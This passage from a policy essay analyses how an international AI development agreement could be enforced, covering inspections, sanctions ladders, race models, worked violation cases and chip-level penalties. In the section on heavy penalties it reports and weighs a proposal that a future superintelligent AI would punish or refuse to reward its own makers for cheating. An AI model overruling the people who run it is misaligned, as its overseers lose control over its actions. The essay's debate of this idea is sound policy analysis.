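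However, an agreement would create many routine duties besides its limit on training. If 200 data centers each file a monthly report, inspectors receive 2,400 reports a year, and if 1% are late, that makes 24 small offenses. These offenses are as ordinary as water theft in Castellón, and they also show which operators are careless.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip and either prove to outsiders what the chip had done or block it from doing certain things. They describe other breaches of intermediate size, such as a country refusing a particular inspection, deploying an unverified model or privately studying how to defeat the device. They think an agreement's stability may depend largely on how well states handle such cases.

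So the premise is reasonable for the duties that accompany a limit on AI development, but much weaker for the large training runs that the limit is meant to prevent.

### 3. Detection before the violation pays off

Small sites are hard to find partly because there are so many candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the smaller group within a year or two. Visiting every site in the larger group would take a much larger organization, and that group doesn't include sites disguised as something else.

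AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who work on-site, question employees and examine the hardware could make it extremely hard to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. It compares this to getting a plane off a runway without an air traffic controller spotting it. That is persuasive for a known data center with inspectors inside, but a government planning a serious violation would use a data center the inspectors didn't know about.

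Koopmanschap and Barten offer a better reason for hope. If governments control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterward. But the parties would know least about one another's chips in the first months, when every member has a clean record and sanctions that escalate with repeat violations are at their mildest.

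### 4. Punishing a great power

Many people doubt that the United States and China could agree on AI limits, let alone punish each other for breaking them. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that the "prevailing assumption" is that cooperation on the gravest AI risks is impossible, although she sees a narrow opening for talks. She reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. If Washington then cut off chips as a penalty, Beijing could present this as containment, even if China had broken the rules.

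Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. It would also keep any dialogue about export controls separate. Thorbecke also wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest. This may be a sensible way to start talks, but it would separate an agreement from the most obvious penalties, which involve chips and trade. Salib's proposal to threaten to throttle trade would instead tie safety to the economic contest, which Beijing already distrusts.

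China and the United States can hurt each other economically. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Within weeks China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions. Both sides were retaliating rather than enforcing an agreement. But the episode is evidence against the claim that no penalty between them is credible, because both imposed or threatened costly measures and then reversed them.

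Second-order free-riding is also less of a problem with only two main parties. Neither government can expect a third country to punish its rival, so it has to act itself or accept the violation. Its most believable threat is to resume its own development, which it may want to do anyway, but doing so would restart the race.

A smaller version might work better. If one country's training run exceeded the limit by 20%, the other could be allowed one run of the same size. The punisher would gain from carrying out the penalty, and the violator would lose its advantage. But there would then be two oversized models instead of one, so this could be acceptable only for small excesses.

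Writing penalties into the agreement beforehand should also make them less provocative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation with limited, agreed verification and enforcement is unlikely to increase the chance of military escalation. It leaves open whether states should also pursue deterrence, which could create enough hostility to undermine cooperation.

The skeptics therefore have a stronger case against ruinous penalties than against modest, prearranged ones.

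### 5. What exclusion would take away

A village that bans a fisherman from its lake takes away his living. The United States or China, if excluded from an AI agreement, could keep most of its chips and would no longer have to obey the limit, though it would lose the benefit of the other side's restraint.

Aarne and Petrie calculated when that loss is large enough to prevent cheating. They set the value of continued mutual compliance at 1, and the value of either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Complying is then better if

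value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much to a country as complying, and an open race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the country does better by complying as long as cheating first would give it less than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection helps because it keeps that chance close to 50%. The threshold is sensitive to how much the country values winning, and falls to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as complying.

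They concede that losing to a rival is probably better than a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, for instance, the 74% falls to 68%. A country far enough ahead to have an 80% chance of winning needs more persuading. It would hold back only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered it something extra.

In the model, any violation ends the agreement, so the only penalty resembles a grim trigger. Aarne and Petrie recognize that real agreements would have to survive small violations. They think an agreement can recover if the violator has not built too large a lead, perhaps after it temporarily accepts more intrusive inspections. This is a good argument for mild penalties after minor breaches, since both countries would lose something valuable if the agreement collapsed over a late report.

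It is no help against a country that has already won and no longer needs the others' restraint.

### 6. Who made the rules

The irrigators Ostrom studied could change the rules they lived under. If two presidents signed an AI agreement, most of the engineers, data center managers and local officials who had to carry it out would have had no say in it. People in that position sometimes cheat their own government as well as foreigners. In 2016, local environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to lower the pollution readings they sent to Beijing.

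Negotiators could let developers and operators help write the technical rules, such as how to count operations or how long to keep records. This would probably reduce honest mistakes. But companies might also write rules that are easy to evade, so the governments would still need to approve the rules.

The states themselves fit the premise better, because a government that signs a treaty has explicitly agreed to it, whereas a farmer may have inherited his village's rules. But laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people obey rules better when they choose them. Models of AI races suggest a more specific reason to care about consent, which is that a promise makes it clearer whom to punish.

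### Punishment in models of an AI race

The Anh Han and his coauthors have studied races between AI developers since *To regulate or not* (2019). In their basic model, two developers must complete a certain number of steps to win a large prize. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions or skip them to save money and move faster. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Developers then tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

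In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), some safe developers also punish unsafe ones. The punishment slows both the rival and the punisher. When the prize is large, the outcome depends on two levels of risk, 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these levels are 33% and 78%.

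| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | What developers do if left alone | What is better for the group | What punishment does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Mostly work safely | Safe work | Changes little |
| 33–78% | Mostly work unsafely | Safe work | Reduces unsafe work |
| Below 33% | Mostly work unsafely | Fast, unsafe work | Can suppress useful progress |

In the middle range, punishment can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. When it slows both equally, stronger punishment is better, but it works across the whole middle range only if it stops both developers completely. In the low range, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little does harm, because it deters risks that were worth taking. Rewarding safe developers avoids that harm, but in the middle range punishment usually works at least as well as rewards.

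Two details of the 2020 model count against mild first responses. The first is that tit-for-tat, in which a developer starts safely and then copies its rival's last move, does not improve the outcome. The developer is half a step behind after the first round and never catches up, because both then move at the same speed, so a single unpunished violation decides the race. Han and colleagues also found that their results barely changed if unsafe developers sometimes got caught and lost that round's earnings. When the prize is large enough, a penalty has to affect a developer's speed to work, which most fines don't do.

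The model imposes the same slowdown for every unsafe move, so it does not test graduated sanctions. It also assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer responsible. If a disaster harmed everyone, society would be better off with safe development even at lower levels of risk, and the range in which punishment does harm would shrink.

Regulators would rarely know which row of the table applied. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) points out that data on a technology's risks are usually scarce early in its development. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a safety promise, not those that never made one. Two developers may promise each other to work safely, and if one breaks the promise, the other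 or an institution slows it down.

When the risk is low, most developers in this version decline to promise and instead work fast, which is better for the group. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers promise, keep their word and punish cheats, but skip precautions when they meet someone who refuses to promise. If the punishment is weak compared with what the punisher loses by imposing it, some developers make promises and then break them.

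This supports treating signatories more strictly than outsiders. It is less reassuring about the outsiders, who in the model can work as dangerously as they like. That does little harm if a disaster ruins only whoever causes it, but the signatories of an agreement meant to prevent a worldwide catastrophe could not ignore a powerful country that had refused to sign.

### Three invented violations

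Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP and requires members to declare any cluster of more than 1,000 H100s before using it. Chips run at 40% of peak speed unless stated otherwise. Each step of the sanctions ladder takes 20 days, as in the earlier example.

If a company brought 2,000 H100s online and declared them three weeks late, the chips could have done about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in those 21 days, or 15% of a run at the limit. Reaching the limit would take them 145 days, so the breakout time is at least that long and the other parties have time for six steps.

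A penalty deters a violation if gain < p × (S + δ × L). The company gained at most three weeks of unobserved use. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of such delays (p), the first penalty is one idle week (S), and the company can expect to lose another three weeks later because of the offense on its record (L). With δ at 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 3), or about 3.3 weeks, which is enough to deter the delay.

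Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, however, a late report would be serious, because the same cluster could exceed that limit in 15 days, before the company had declared the cluster.

Governments might also claim to have lost chips they had hidden. If chips need a license to run, Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing licenses to those reported missing. This penalty is unusually well targeted because it stops a government from using chips it has hidden without harming one that really lost them.

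A laboratory training a model on 10,000 H100s could easily exceed the limit by 20% by accident, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This would happen if its engineers planned the run expecting the chips to achieve 40% of peak speed and the chips actually achieved 48%.

The run crosses the limit on day 29 and ends on day 35, so sanctions that escalate in 20-day steps could not stop it, but they may not need to. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, exceeding the limit by 20% gains a developer about two months of ordinary progress. A rival that obeyed the limit would catch up in that time, so the excess would not amount to a breakout.

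The penalty therefore has to cancel a lead of about two months. Suppose inspectors detect 80% of such excesses and the laboratory has to wait one month before its next large run. If its record is expected to add another two months of delay later, the expected penalty is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 2), or about 2.2 months, which is just enough. A third excess of the same size would be hard to explain as a mistake and would deserve a much longer delay.

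A government that secretly trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the limit, on 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days. If foreign intelligence found the run on day 10, other governments would have 19 days left, which is not enough for even one step of the sanctions ladder. If the finished model would give the government a lasting advantage, the breakout time would be 29 days, too short for the ladder to work.

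Let the advantage be worth 100, on a scale where permanent exclusion costs 54 in present value, as it did in the earlier example. Exclusion alone could not deter the run even if detection were certain. The position changes if detection also leads the others to stop the run before it ends. With a chance q of stopping it, cheating does not pay if

(1 − q) × 100 < q × 54

This holds when q is above about 65%. Stopping the work can succeed where a penalty alone fails, because it removes the gain.

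A smaller secret site with 10,000 chips would take 290 days to complete the same run. If the other parties discovered it on day 70, they would have time for eleven steps, but they would still have little reason to start with a warning. Ostrom's reasons for leniency do not apply, because hiding that many chips would be deliberate rather than a counting error.

| | Late declaration | Run 20% over | Secret run, ten times the limit |
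|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Breakout time | At least 145 days | No breakout, a two-month lead | 29 days |
| Complete steps after detection | Six | None before the run ends | None |
| Gain | 3 weeks of use | 2 months of lead | 100 |
| Expected cost of cheating | 3.3 weeks | 2.2 months | At most 54 from exclusion |
| Mild first penalty | Enough | Just enough | Far too little |

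The gains, penalties and chances of detection are all invented, and a slightly weaker penalty would fail in the second case. The conclusion about the secret run depends less on the exact numbers, because a mild penalty would still be too small even if the advantage were worth a tenth as much.

### Heavy penalties from the first offense

One alternative is to make the penalty for every violation larger than the possible gain. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, October 2026) proposes an unusual version, in which people publicly agree that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking a widely endorsed AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligent AI would eventually enforce this. If it shared broad human values and learned how its creators had cheated, it could punish them or refuse to reward them.

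The proposal provides a way to punish a violator that has already won, which exclusion cannot do. It also requires no inspectors or coalition of states. But it would deter a cheat only if the cheat expected its AI to side with the injured countries against its own makers. If a government thought the chance of this was one in four, the penalty would have to exceed four times the gain. Manheim accepts that an AI loyal only to its makers might not punish them, but considers building such an AI self-defeating because nobody could trust it. A government with great confidence in its engineers might disagree. Other governments might be alarmed by the idea of asking an AI to overrule the people who run it.

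Manheim expects the idea to shift incentives at least marginally but does not offer it as a complete system. The proposal also does not distinguish a first offense from a third.

States could impose heavy penalties themselves, but punishing every violation severely can encourage larger ones. The economist George Stigler observed in 1970 that a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Similarly, a laboratory that faced ruin for exceeding a limit by 20% would have no reason to stop there, and it would have a strong reason to conceal an honest mistake. Heavy first penalties make more sense for acts that nobody commits by accident.

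### Penalties that apply themselves

Automatic penalties would avoid the delay while governments argue. A chip could block a prohibited job from starting, or run more slowly after its owner missed a report. No government would have to volunteer to impose the penalty, and none could veto it.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on rules built into chips. If a country cheats under a verification agreement, the others can free their own chips at once and respond. If a country secretly learns to bypass built-in rules, its rivals' chips remain restricted while it pulls ahead. A software flaw might let it unlock many chips quickly.

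They make an exception for a violation that could cause a catastrophe or give the violator a decisive advantage before others could respond, perhaps within hours. In April 2025 they did not find such a scenario particularly plausible. The secret run above would take 29 days, long enough for governments to respond if they act immediately, but too short if they need 20 days for each step. The case for automatic penalties therefore depends partly on how fast governments can act.

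A chip that counts operations also cannot distinguish an accidental violation from a deliberate one, or take into account an engineer's explanation of why the count was wrong. Automatic responses are safest when they are easy to reverse, such as a pause that inspectors can lift the same day.

### Mild steps for small breaches, immediate stoppage for grave ones

A split system would use graduated sanctions for minor breaches and skip them for serious ones. After a late report, the parties would ask for an explanation, then inspect more often, then shorten the operator's chip licenses. After a training run slightly over the limit, they would delay the next run. They would impose an immediate halt for a run at several times the limit, an undeclared cluster large enough to exceed the limit, or a disabled monitor.

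The halt would come before anyone decided who was at fault, and work would resume if inspectors found an innocent explanation. If an honest site has a 2% chance each year of a false alarm that stops work for ten days, it loses an average of 0.2 days a year, which is minor compared with the harm from expulsion or an airstrike. Punishment could follow later, once the facts were clear and delay was no longer dangerous.

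Such a system needs a clear boundary between minor and grave breaches, and a clever cheat would stay just on the minor side. The parties could count repeated small breaches together, so that a third within a year would also bring a halt. It would be better to define the boundary in advance, by the size of a breach and whether it was concealed, than to vote after each breach, when governments would be tempted to excuse their friends.

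The harder problem is carrying out the halt against a great power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, to prevent abuse, a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. If the United States and China were both on that list, each could keep its own chips running while it violated the agreement. The earlier idea of requiring two approvals out of three would solve this in principle, if the chips had working locks and the international body could decide within days.

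Neither licenses nor a cutoff of supplies would stop a 29-day run on hidden chips without locks. The other parties could then negotiate under threat, attempt sabotage or use force, all of which they could do without an agreement.
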